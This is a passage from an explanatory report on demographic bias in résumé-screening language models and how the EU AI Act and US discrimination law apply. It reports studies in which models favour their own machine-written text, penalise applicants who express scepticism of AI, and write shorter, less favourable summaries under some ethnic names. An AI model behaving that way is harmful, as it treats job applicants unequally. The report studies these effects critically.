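A median cutoff should select about half the candidates, but the cutoff for GPT-4o selected 68 per cent of men and 68 per cent of women, presumably because many candidates tied at the median. The cutoff for Llama 4 Maverick selected 56 per cent of men and 52 per cent of women. GPT-4o's cutoff was therefore less strict, which could explain part of the difference between GPT-4o's ratio of 0.77 and Llama 4 Maverick's ratio of 0.69.

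Moving a cutoff changes how many people advance but not their order, whereas other procedures can change the order too. In *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, Gao and Jiang (2026) compared two procedures on 600 constructed pairs of résumés and jobs, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In the ordinary procedure, the model judged each pair once. In the alternative, one AI agent represented the employer and another the candidate, and they exchanged evidence before deciding. With two agents, the share of applications that advanced rose from 33.3 to 39.3 per cent for GPT-5.5 and from 34.0 to 35.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. Some applications that had passed the single judgment now failed, and no cutoff on the single judgment picked out the ones that the two agents consistently advanced. The choice of procedure therefore still affects individual applicants with models from 2026, though these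 results don't show whether either procedure favours a demographic group.

### When a manager reads a summary

Some employers prefer to have a model summarise each résumé and leave the decision to a manager. The model then produces no score or recommendation, so a fairness test has to measure something else, such as whether the summaries are equally good for every group.

Zollo and colleagues showed how such a test can mislead. GPT-4o wrote 250 résumés, without names, for a social worker's job in New York. The researchers made four copies of each, with names typical of White, Black, Asian and Hispanic people. Five small open models then summarised each of the 1,000 résumés in two or three sentences. The researchers measured the summaries' quality with ROUGE, a score for how closely a text's wording matches a reference. The much larger Llama 3 70B wrote the reference summaries.

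All five models scored within 0.02 across the four groups, and Llama-2-7B had the highest average, so an employer might reasonably have chosen it. But when Llama 3 70B rated each summary from 1 to 10 and selected candidates with at least a 9 for interviews, Llama-2-7B's summaries led to interview rates that differed by up to 5.2 percentage points between groups. White candidates were selected more often than Black and Hispanic candidates with identical résumés. With summaries from Gemma-2-2B, the gap was under two percentage points.

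The simulated manager also received the names, so it could have introduced the bias. To check, Zollo and colleagues had Llama-2-7B summarise the résumés without names and added the names afterwards. The interview rates then ranged only from 36.4 to 38.4 per cent, which suggests that most of the original gap came from how the model summarised résumés that included names.

Another of the models, Qwen2-7B, summarized the same résumé under two names. Its summary for "John Harris" was 1,009 characters long and called him compassionate, while its summary for "Diego Hernandez" was 733 characters long and left that word out. The shorter summary got the better ROUGE score, 0.42 against 0.33, but only Harris got an interview. Zollo and colleagues suggest also comparing the summaries' length, tone and use of words that matter for the job. Gemma-2-2B did better than Llama-2-7B on all of these.

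The gaps are small, since 5.2 points is 13 résumés out of 250 and two points is five. Because the summaries and the manager's ratings both involved random sampling, some gap between the best-treated and worst-treated of the four groups would appear by chance alone. A real manager might also open the original résumé or care less about adjectives. The experiment shows that equal summary quality does not guarantee equal treatment, but it does not show how large the effect would be in an actual company.

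### Models that prefer their own writing

Many applicants now write their résumés with a language model, so a model used for screening may judge text it wrote itself. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested this situation with 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools became common. Nine models each read the résumés without their opening summaries and wrote new summaries. Each model then compared its own summary with the human-written one for the same person, shown in random order, and chose the stronger.

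Xu and colleagues measured

self-preference = Pr[model chooses its own text] − Pr[model chooses the other text]

A model with no preference scores zero. A model that chooses its own text 91 per cent of the time scores 82 points.

Eight of the nine models preferred their own summaries, by 26 to 98 points. Some of those summaries may have been better, so the researchers adjusted for features such as length, tone and vocabulary. Five larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, still preferred their own text by 67 to 82 points. The preference was weaker in small models, at 28 points for Mistral 7B and about 12 for a three-billion-parameter version of Llama. Statistical adjustments can miss aspects of good writing, but human judges also compared the summaries. Three of the models tended to choose their own summary even where the judges preferred the human-written one.

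Much of what is called self-preference could be a preference for machine-written prose in general. When GPT-4o compared its own summaries with DeepSeek-V3's, it chose DeepSeek-V3's more often, by 39 points. After adjustment, only DeepSeek-V3 clearly preferred its own text to that of both rivals. If the preference is general, applicants would gain from using any capable model, not just the one the employer uses.

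To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists for 24 occupations. The screening model chose four résumés from a pool of ten, which included two for each of five candidates, one with a human-written summary and one with a summary by the model itself. Without bias, each kind would have taken two places on average. Résumés with the model's summaries were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation, with some of the largest differences in sales and accounting.

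Applicants who write their own résumés are at a disadvantage, whether they do so on principle, because they lack money or because they don't know the tools. If access to the tools differs between groups, the result is a group disparity. Suppose 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B use the favoured tool, and the groups are otherwise equal. The impact ratio would be 0.76 if users had a 60 per cent advantage and 0.88 if they had a 23 per cent advantage. Xu and colleagues raise the possibility of unequal access but did not measure it.

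They also tried two remedies. Instructing the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut the bias from 79 points to 30 for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o. Taking a majority vote between the main model and two very small ones cut GPT-4o's bias to 30. However, replacing the two small models' votes with coin tosses would have cut it to 41, so much of the improvement may come from adding noise to the decision.

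Some résumé-screening models also respond to what applicants say about AI. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (Mao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the introductions of 566 real résumés to express different attitudes to AI. The sceptical version was professional in tone and stressed checking AI's work and keeping people in charge. All seven models tested preferred a version that didn't mention AI to the sceptical one. The sceptical version's loss rate exceeded its win rate by 62 percentage points with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 58 with Gemini 3 Flash and 13 with GPT-4o. This bias would affect demographic groups unequally if some are more sceptical of AI than others, but the study did not examine this.

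### The order in which candidates appear

A screener that compares candidates has to list them in some order, and that order can strongly affect a language model's choice. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) presented the same candidates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in six orders. The study was designed so that the models would choose a particular candidate about half the time, but the probability of choosing that candidate varied markedly with the order. For GPT-4, it was often close to zero or one.

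Order effects also appeared in later models. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o on scenarios about different professions, some of which put the man first. After setting aside variation due to other factors, order accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in Claude's judgments and 27 per cent in GPT-4o's. It accounted for 0.2 per cent among people in an earlier study. The effect differed greatly between professions, so a correction that worked for one might fail for another. However, the task was not hiring, and both models are now old.

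Scoring each candidate separately prevents the order of candidates from affecting the scores, but the order of facts within a description still can. In *On Psychology of AI* (2025), models rated candidates described by the same adjectives in different orders. ChatGPT and Claude usually gave both versions the same score. Gemini more often gave a higher score to the version that listed the negative traits before the positive ones.

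An order effect can produce racial or sex bias when the order of the candidates correlates with race or sex. Suppose a model choosing between two equal candidates picks the one listed first 65 per cent of the time. If the software lists people alphabetically, those with surnames near the start of the alphabet gain an advantage, which would favour some ethnic groups over others because surnames are not spread evenly across them. Listing people by time of application would favour those who could apply as soon as the job appeared.

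For pairs, Mao and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the probabilities, which in this example gives (65 + 35) / 2, or 50 per cent. Three candidates can appear in six orders, but ten can appear in more than 3.6 million, so for longer lists the software can only shuffle the candidates several times and average the results.

### Small gaps over several stages

The résumé screen is seldom the only step. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes commercial AI tools for writing job descriptions, finding candidates, matching résumés, running game-based tests and analysing video interviews. An applicant has to pass every stage that the employer uses, so the overall selection rate is the product of the pass rates:

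overall rate = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each rate covers only those who reached that stage. The impact ratios multiply in the same way:

| Stage | Group A passes | Group B passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé screen | 50% | 46.0% | 0.92 |
| Online test | 40% | 36.8% | 0.92 |
| Video interview | 50% | 46.0% | 0.92 |
| Final interview | 50% | 46.0% | 0.92 |
| Whole process | 5% | 3.6% | 0.72 |

Every stage is well above four-fifths, but the whole process is below it.

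Gaps don't always accumulate like this, because each stage changes who is left. In the cutoff example, group B's average score was 0.2 standard deviations lower than group A's, but among those who pass a cutoff that admits 10 per cent of group A, the difference is only about 0.03. A later stage that measured the same thing would show little difference between the groups. If the original gap came from biased scoring rather than ability, the group B members who passed would tend to be slightly more able than their scores suggest, so a fair later stage would pass more of them. The product in the table applies when every stage introduces a new disadvantage.

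Bias can also repeat across employers. Stanford researchers studied Pymetrics, whose hiring assessments use games rather than a language model. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, they found adverse impact on Black and Asian applicants in many individual positions, but none when they pooled all the vendor's recommendations. A tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse work and rarely for finance can look neutral on average.

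Sharing a vendor also makes employers' rejections more correlated. Suppose someone applies to five employers, each with a 40 per cent pass rate. If the decisions are independent, the chance of failing all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. If all five use one tool that gives the same answer every time, the chance is 60 per cent. Employers usually differ in their jobs and settings, so the real figure would fall between these two. Fortune (2026) reports that a Pymetrics recommendation only moves an applicant into a pool that a person reviews.

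### People who review a model's recommendations

Human review is common. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21 per cent of companies rejected applicants without human review. The paper's own experiment tested whether reviewers correct a biased tool.

The 528 participants, recruited online in the United States, each saw a job description and five résumés. Two résumés belonged to White men and two to Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and earlier raters had judged these four about equally qualified. The fifth candidate was clearly unsuitable, included to check that participants were paying attention. Participants had four minutes to choose three people for interview, so anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate had to choose two from one group and one from the other. In most rounds they also saw recommendations presented as coming from an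 AI, which the researchers had set in advance. Recommendations with "moderate" bias imitated preferences the researchers had measured in three real models.

These are the results for high-paid jobs:

| AI's recommendations | AI favours White candidates | People favour White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
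| Moderately favour the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Only the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants treated the groups alike when they received no advice or neutral advice, but when the advice was moderately biased, they reproduced its bias almost exactly. They resisted slightly, and only when the recommendations were most extreme. Results for low-paid jobs were similar, though participants resisted extreme advice somewhat more.

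Participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor still largely followed them when it recommended only non-White candidates for high-paid jobs. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand seemed to shift choices about 13 per cent away from racial stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant.

The design made it easy to agree with the tool. The candidates were equally good, so following the advice didn't mean choosing a weaker one, and time was short. The experiment can't show how often people would overrule a tool that preferred an obviously weaker candidate. Most participants also had little hiring experience, although experience made no clear difference to the results.

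People may follow biased advice because they don't notice the bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) reports a study in which 260 people received algorithmic advice on German and Turkish job candidates, and the bias went unnoticed in about 60 per cent of cases. A reviewer who sees a few applicants at a time is unlikely to spot a pattern that shows only across hundreds.

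Evidence from a working recruitment business is more encouraging. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies handled by Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, a matching model listed 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could use the list and then search further, or ignore it and search on their own. The researchers calculated the ratio of women's chance of being contacted to men's.

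| Who chose the candidates | Women's chance divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Model alone (its top-ranked candidates) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who ignored the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the list, then searched | 0.85 |

When recruiters checked the list, the ratio was 0.79 for the people they contacted from it and 0.88 for those they found afterwards. Women's share was higher among the profiles recruiters opened than among those that appeared on screen, and higher still among those they contacted.

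Recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the job's difficulty or industry, so the vacancies in the two groups may have differed. A ratio of 1 may also not be the right target, because the ratio compares women and men across the whole database rather than among those qualified for each job. But the mix of vacancies doesn't explain everything, since men were over-represented within about 85 per cent of job categories.

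Several differences could explain why Jobindex's recruiters moved away from their model's choices while Wilson and colleagues' participants copied theirs. The recruiters were professionals, could consider candidates outside the list, and contacted about 23 people per vacancy. Their search results hid names, photographs and gender. The participants had four minutes to choose between equally qualified candidates, with the AI's preference displayed beside each name.

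Time pressure may matter especially. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of medical staff examining tissue images, it did not make people follow wrong AI advice significantly more often, but it made the effect on their judgments more severe. A better tool can also make people less careful. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had high-quality AI. Reviewers can also bring their own bias. In another study Kaya and Bogers cite, gender bias persisted in some professions even when people assessed AI-generated candidate lists that were balanced by gender.

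The most basic condition is that someone reads the applications the tool rejected, because a reviewer who sees only the recommended applicants can't approve anyone the tool wrongly left out. Suppose the tool recommends 40 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B, and a fair-minded reviewer approves 80 per cent of those recommended in each group. If nobody reads the rest, the final rates are 32 and 24 per cent, and the impact ratio stays at 0.75. If the reviewer also reads the rest and approves 20 per cent of them in each group, the rates become 44 and 38 per cent, and the ratio rises to 0.86.

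### Tools that change purpose

An employer might buy a model to help recruiters write polite feedback to applicants. A recruiter might then paste in thirty résumés and ask which five look best. The model's weights are the same and the supplier's tests may have been sound, but those tests covered the tone of letters, not the ranking of applicants.

Even a small change in the question can affect how a model treats different groups. Gerszberg and colleagues found that their models tended to favour women over men in hiring, but the gap was much smaller when the models were asked how qualified each candidate was. Non-binary candidates generally received the highest qualification ratings but had no consistent advantage in hiring. A tool could therefore pass a test of its qualification ratings and still favour one group when an employer used it to make offers.

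A tool's purpose can also change without anyone deciding to change it. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) describes a tool that sorts applications for academic jobs, where a single post can attract well over a hundred. The tool only suggests a reading order, and the committee still reads every file and makes every decision. This protects applicants as long as the committee finishes reading the files. If it runs out of time after 30 of 150, the reading order becomes a cutoff that excludes 80 per cent of the applicants.

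### Past decisions in later prompts

The employer may also feed the screener's results back into it. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) describes a system that puts three to twenty sample résumés in the prompt to guide the model's judgments. If an employer uses the résumés of people it recently hired, its past decisions become part of the prompt without any change to the model's weights.

A simple calculation shows how a gap could grow. Let b be the gap that the model would produce without examples, and let k be the fraction of the previous round's gap that the examples carry forward. Then

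gapₜ₊₁ = b + k × gapₜ

When k is less than 1, the gap settles at b / (1 − k). A two-point gap would grow to four points if half of it carried forward, and to ten if four-fifths did. The value of k for a real screener is unknown, but an employer could keep it low by choosing examples from both groups and checking the decisions behind them.

Jobindex may be a real case of past decisions still having an effect after a reform, though through training rather than prompts. In 2021 the company stopped showing recruiters names and photographs in search results. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the recommendation model introduced in 2023 had nevertheless learned from choices recruiters made when they could still see this information.

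Hiring decisions can also affect who makes later decisions. Mao and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate company boards, giving all the members of each board the same attitude to AI. Boards that trusted AI approved 86.5 per cent of proposals containing a fatal flaw, while sceptical boards approved 14.9 per cent. Both approved 97.5 per cent of the sound proposals. If a company's AI screener filtered out sceptics, the company might lose the people most likely to question the screener. The simulation can't establish that this would happen, because the prompts set the members' attitudes, and characters told to be sceptical will naturally be harder to persuade.

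Feedback from hiring is one-sided even when the employer collects it carefully, because the employer sees how the people it hires perform but not how the people it rejected would have performed. If the screener wrongly rejects good applicants from one group, the employer won't have the examples of their success that would help correct the screener.

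## What rules about training data cover, and what they leave out

Lawmakers who want to prevent bias in AI often start with the training data. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the main example. It is largely a product-safety law, built on the same framework as the EU's rules for toys and medical devices, so a company has to show that its product meets certain requirements before selling it. Most of the requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems, including those intended for recruiting or selecting people. The Act exempts some systems that do only minor or preparatory work, unless they profile people, so software that scores job applicants would normally count as high-risk.

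The high-risk duties don't bind a résumé screener yet. After an amendment in July 2026, they will start on 2 December 2027.

### What Article 10 requires

The main rule on data is in the amended official text of the European Commission's *Article 10*. It covers the data developers use to fit a model's weights (training data), tune the model (validation data) and check it independently before release (testing data).

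The provider must manage all three with practices suited to the system's purpose. It must consider where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, what they are supposed to measure, and whether there are enough of them. It must look for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take suitable steps to prevent or reduce them.

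The datasets must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They have to suit the people the system will be used on and the setting in which it will operate. For example, a vendor that trained a screener on the résumés of American engineers would have to ask whether the data were suitable for selecting nurses in Portugal.

The duties in Article 10 of the EU AI Act fall on the provider of the high-risk system. For a hiring screener built on a bought-in model, the provider is normally the software vendor, not the company that trained the model or the employer that uses the screener. The vendor may never have seen the training data. If a system is developed without training, Article 10 covers only the testing data, but the Act doesn't say whether this limit applies when the vendor's product contains a model someone else trained. The rule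 for trained systems covers any that "make use of techniques involving the training of AI models", which seems to include such a product.

### What an examination of the data would reveal

The screener has four steps that can change who gets an interview. An examination of its datasets would reveal something about two of them.

| Step | What the data could reveal | What they would not reveal |
|---|---|---|
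| Prompt | Associations that a prompt might trigger, such as between names and jobs | Whether the template includes names or tells the model to prefer recent graduates |
| Sampling settings | Nothing | A temperature of zero that turns a slight preference into exclusion |
| Selection step | Bias in the data used to train a reward model | How much best-of-n amplifies a trait |
| Decision rule | Nothing | The cutoff, and whether anyone reads the rejected applications |

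The four versions of the simplified screener described earlier had identical weights, but their impact ratios ranged from 0 to 0.97. Their training data would also have been identical, so examining it would have produced the same report for all four.

The rules on testing data are more relevant to this problem, because a vendor needs a representative set of résumés to measure how the screener behaves. But Article 10 sets standards for the test set, not for the screener's results. A test set can be balanced between men and women even if the screener rejects every woman in it.

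Some data that influence decisions may fall outside the article. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters. If an employer puts the résumés of twenty recent hires into the prompt as examples, the résumés affect the model's judgments without changing any parameters, so they don't appear to count as training data.

### The argument that the Act overlooks other sources

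Meding searched the EU AI Act for terms such as "discrimination", "fairness" and "bias" and found that, among the requirements for high-risk systems, only Articles 10 and 15 mention bias or discrimination explicitly. Article 10 covers the data used to develop a system, while Article 15 covers biased outputs only when they might feed back into a system that continues to learn after release. Meding concludes that the Act's non-discrimination requirements focus mainly on data and tend to leave out other sources of bias, such as algorithm design choices.

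The phrase "relevant design choices" in Article 10 most naturally refers to choices about the data, because it is the first item in a list of practices for managing datasets. On that reading, it does not answer this criticism.

Meding also doubts that providers can carry out the examination well. The Act doesn't define bias. Most fairness metrics measure outputs, and methods for finding bias in inputs are less developed. A provider would have to judge which biases in the data are likely to cause discrimination, but it's very hard to predict what a large model will do in an individual case. Nobody could have learned from a dataset that adding Meta's company description to a prompt would create the gaps that Karvonen and Marks measured.

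Others see the Act's focus on data as a strength. Meding cites Borgesius and colleagues, who argue that the Act tries to remedy bias at its root. That is a good reason to examine data when the model has learned a stereotype, but examining data doesn't help when the bias comes from an employer's instruction or cutoff.

In a student thesis, *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, Deman (2026) compares the Act with the sources of bias at the planning, development and use stages. Deman finds a gap in its coverage of emergent bias, which appears only in use. Deman also argues that the Act can reduce bias as a technical problem but is poorly suited to deciding what counts as discrimination, which remains a matter for existing non-discrimination law.

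The European Parliament and Council have since acknowledged, in a recital of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, that harmful biases could result from the actions of deployers as well as developers. The regulation therefore lets deployers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it afterwards.

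The provision removes one obstacle for an employer that wants to compare interview rates by ethnicity, but it also states that it creates no obligation to look for bias.

### Risk management and testing

A search for words like "bias" may understate the Act's reach. Several provisions that apply to the whole system protect "fundamental rights", which include the right not to suffer discrimination. The Council of the EU added fundamental rights to the risk-management rules in 2022, which Meding takes as a sign that lawmakers wanted those rules to cover discrimination.

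Article 9 has the broadest scope. Throughout the system's life, the provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system before release. For the screener, that system includes the vendor's template, sampling settings, selection step and default cutoff, so a vendor that tested only the underlying model would struggle to show that it had complied.

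The Act lets the vendor decide what counts as passing. It requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" (as worded in *Article 9*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision), but doesn't name a metric or a threshold. In the earlier cutoff example, the most lenient rule gave an impact ratio of 0.92, but members of the disfavoured group were 30 per cent more likely to be rejected. A vendor could truthfully report only the first figure. Meding warns of such "fairness hacking", in which a company picks whichever metric makes its system look fair.

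*AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary of the draft European standard by DIN, Germany's standards body, states that providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk but that the standard doesn't specify acceptable levels. Vendors of recruitment software also assess their own compliance, so no outside body has to approve their criteria before they sell the software.

Article 9 is also limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users adequate technical information. If an employer raises the cutoff until only 1 per cent of applicants pass, the provider may have done enough to comply by warning against this in the instructions.

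The documentation rules give the defence some further support. The provider's technical file must include the metrics it used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts", which are hard to measure from data alone. The instructions for deployers must also describe the system's performance for specific groups, but only "when appropriate".

Meding's criticism is right about the explicit rules on bias but too strong if applied to the whole Act, because the Act's risk management rules can cover a disparity caused by a prompt or a default cutoff. But the Act doesn't set a limit on how large that disparity may be.

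### Human oversight

Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively and prevent or reduce risks to fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

Awareness may not be enough, since some participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment followed biased recommendations that they rated as poor. The Act doesn't require a provider to measure whether overseers catch errors, or require anyone to read the applications that a screener rejects.

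### Accuracy and feedback loops

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level and its metrics in the instructions. An average can easily hide a problem with one group. Mire and colleagues found that reward models were about four percentage points less accurate on texts that software had rewritten into African American Language. If 5 per cent of applicants wrote that way, a drop of that size would lower overall accuracy by only 0.2 points.

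The rule on feedback loops is more specific. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, the provider must eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. The rule's scope depends on what "learn" means. An employer that adds its recent hires to the prompt creates a feedback loop without changing the model's weights, and under the assumptions used earlier, a two-point gap could grow to ten. If a regulator takes learning to mean a change in the weights, the rule does not cover this loop.

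### What the employer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. An employer must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the automatic logs that it controls for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system on them.

Two of these duties bear on bias. Under the first, the employer must make sure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, to the extent that it controls them. That makes sense for a batch of data, but it's unclear how a single résumé could be representative. The duty might cover the job description or the example résumés in a prompt, since the Act defines input data broadly as the data from which a system produces its output. The duty doesn't cover the cutoff, which isn't input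 to the model.

The employer must also monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the instructions require it to compare interview rates by sex every month, the comparison could expose a disparity from any of the four steps. If they require it only to watch for software errors, an employer could follow them fully and never calculate a selection rate. An employer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must stop using it and inform the vendor and the authorities, but it might have no such reason until somebody checks for a disparity.

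### Impact assessments and monitoring after sale

A fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 would cover the decision rule more directly, because the deployer has to describe the processes in which it will use the system. The deployer must also identify who is likely to be affected, what might harm them and how people will oversee the system. But the Act doesn't require the deployer to test outcomes, and Meding notes that methods for these assessments are still underdeveloped.

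Most private employers don't have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, the duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain systems for credit scoring and insurance. An ordinary company that screens job applicants is exempt, but a city council that used the same screening system would need an assessment. Meding's statement that private parties are exempt is too broad, since the duty covers some private companies.

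National governments may be able to demand more of deployers. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum that member states can exceed, whereas the Act fully harmonises the duties of providers.

Article 72 requires the vendor to keep collecting and analysing information about how the system performs after a sale, including information from deployers. This could catch problems that appear only in use. But the article doesn't list selection rates as something to collect, and a vendor may not know which applicants the employer interviewed, let alone their ethnicity. The 2026 regulation dropped a plan for the European Commission to impose a binding template. The Commission must instead publish guidance that includes a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for recruitment systems begin.

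### Who answers for a shared system

Three organisations usually shape a screener. The model's provider knows the training data but not how the model will be used. The vendor knows the intended use and writes most of the prompt, but usually can't inspect the training data. The employer chooses the cutoff and sees the applicants, but may not be able to read the vendor's prompt. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) adds a role for companies that fine-tune a model before others build on it.

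The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Their providers must publish a summary of the training content and give technical information to companies that build on the model. But Meding finds that these rules address discrimination only implicitly, through provisions on systemic risk and serious incidents. Meding also points out that a provider's fairness tests may be incomplete or inappropriate if the provider doesn't know where deployers will use the system.

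Contracts are supposed to cover what the rules about training data leave out. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendment expressly includes suppliers of AI models and adds fines for breaches. The companies still have to negotiate what is necessary, and a small vendor may have little power to get more than standard documents from a large model provider.

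Supervision also depends on who developed the model. If one company develops both the model and the screener, the EU's AI Office will generally supervise the screener. If the screener's vendor uses another company's model, national authorities supervise the screener and the Commission supervises the model.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

An employer that deploys a vendor's AI system can unintentionally take on all the vendor's duties. Article 25 of the EU AI Act treats a deployer as a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a "substantial modification" to one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

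Applying these rules to the screener is harder than stating them:

- If the employer types a job description into the field that the vendor provides, it remains a deployer.
- If it rewrites the vendor's template to favour recent graduates, it may have made a substantial modification. The answer depends on what the vendor planned for and whether the new wording affects compliance.
- If it raises the cutoff from 7 to 9 using a setting in the software, the vendor presumably planned for that. The employer probably remains a deployer, even though the stricter cutoff could affect the impact ratio more than the new wording.
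- If a recruiter uses a tool for writing polite letters to rank thirty résumés, the employer has arguably changed the tool's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system.

In the last case, the employer would have to meet the requirements on data, risk management and testing. The tool's original supplier would normally have to provide documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing. But it does not have to do any of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. An employer that ignored such a term could be responsible for a system it cannot examine.

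A separate test determines when a company becomes the provider of a modified general-purpose model. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, explains that the change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses a threshold of one-third of the computing power used to train the original model. Changing a prompt or temperature setting involves no training, so it would fall far below that threshold even if it greatly changed which applicants got interviews.

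CERRE's think-tank report *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026) describes the AI Office as still developing guidelines on high-risk classification, responsibilities along the supply chain and substantial modification. Employers may need this guidance, since a compliance adviser reports in IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that many deployers read the provider's obligations and assume that compliance is "the vendor's job".

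### The position in December 2026

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late technical standards and to member states that had not yet set up the necessary authorities. According to CERRE, the Commission had proposed tying the start to the availability of standards and guidance, but lawmakers preferred fixed dates.

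Many screeners could stay outside the rules for longer. If a vendor lawfully puts a system on the market before December 2027, the Act will apply to it only after a significant change in its design. The vendor can keep selling copies of the same version. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private employers have no such deadline. As with substantial modification, it is unclear whether a new system prompt or a newer model behind the same screen would count as a significant change.

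The European standard on managing bias is still a draft. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) lists an English version, prEN 18283, dated November 2026. The standard on quality management is further along; voting on it closed in June, according to CEN's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). A company that follows a standard can be legally presumed to comply with the EU AI Act, but only after the Commission has published a reference to that standard in the EU's Official Journal.

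The draft is broader than Article 10. It covers any data used to build or assess a system, and bias from "algorithm design choices", which could include sampling settings and selection steps. But Meding cautions that standards bodies must work within the law and can't necessarily demand tests of outputs where the Act requires only an examination of inputs.

The draft also concerns bias that is unwanted by the provider and deployer "according to their specification of the AI system". The specification is a sensible starting point because engineers need to know what a system is meant to do. But if a hiring system's specification calls for recent graduates, the resulting disadvantage for older applicants may not count as unwanted.

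The final text could arrive quickly. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies responsible for the work, announced a temporary measure that lets them publish delayed AI standards without a formal vote if the public enquiry on the draft has a positive outcome. They would address any comments from the enquiry in the next version, so a criticism of how the draft defines bias might not change the first standard that companies use.

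## Which discrimination laws reach the deployed system

The AI Act regulates how companies build, document and supervise AI systems. Discrimination law concerns how an employer treats people, so a woman who loses an interview because of her sex may have a claim whether the cause was the screener's model weights, a line in its prompt, the reward model or the cutoff. The cause still affects who is liable, what she has to prove and what the employer would have to change.

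### A prompt that names a protected trait

If an employer's template tells the model to prefer men, rejected women have a strong claim of disparate treatment under Title VII, because the employer chose a rule that depends on sex. It makes no difference that software applied the rule. Men could challenge an instruction to prefer women in the same way. Merely mentioning a trait is not enough for such a claim. An instruction to ignore race, for example, gives nobody an advantage.

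The law is less clear when nobody instructed the model to discriminate, but it accepts a résumé under one name and rejects the same résumé under another. A matched-pair test can show that the name made the difference, but American disparate-treatment law also requires intent, and it is unclear whose intent would count. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, raises this problem for the similar requirement in constitutional law. The candidates include the people whose past decisions became training data, the developers who built and tested the system, and the people who used it.

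In 2024, a federal court dismissed claims of intentional discrimination against the software company Workday because awareness of a tool's discriminatory effects was not enough to show intent. An applicant who lost an interview because their name affected a model's output would probably have to rely on disparate impact instead.

### A neutral prompt with unequal results

The earlier screener invited 80 of 200 men and 45 of 150 women. For this example, we assume its template includes an instruction to look for "cultural fit". A disparate-impact claim under Title VII has three stages.

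**The disparity.** The claimant must show a significant gap and tie it to a particular practice. The impact ratio is below four-fifths, but courts also consider whether chance could explain the difference. A common test divides the gap by its standard error:

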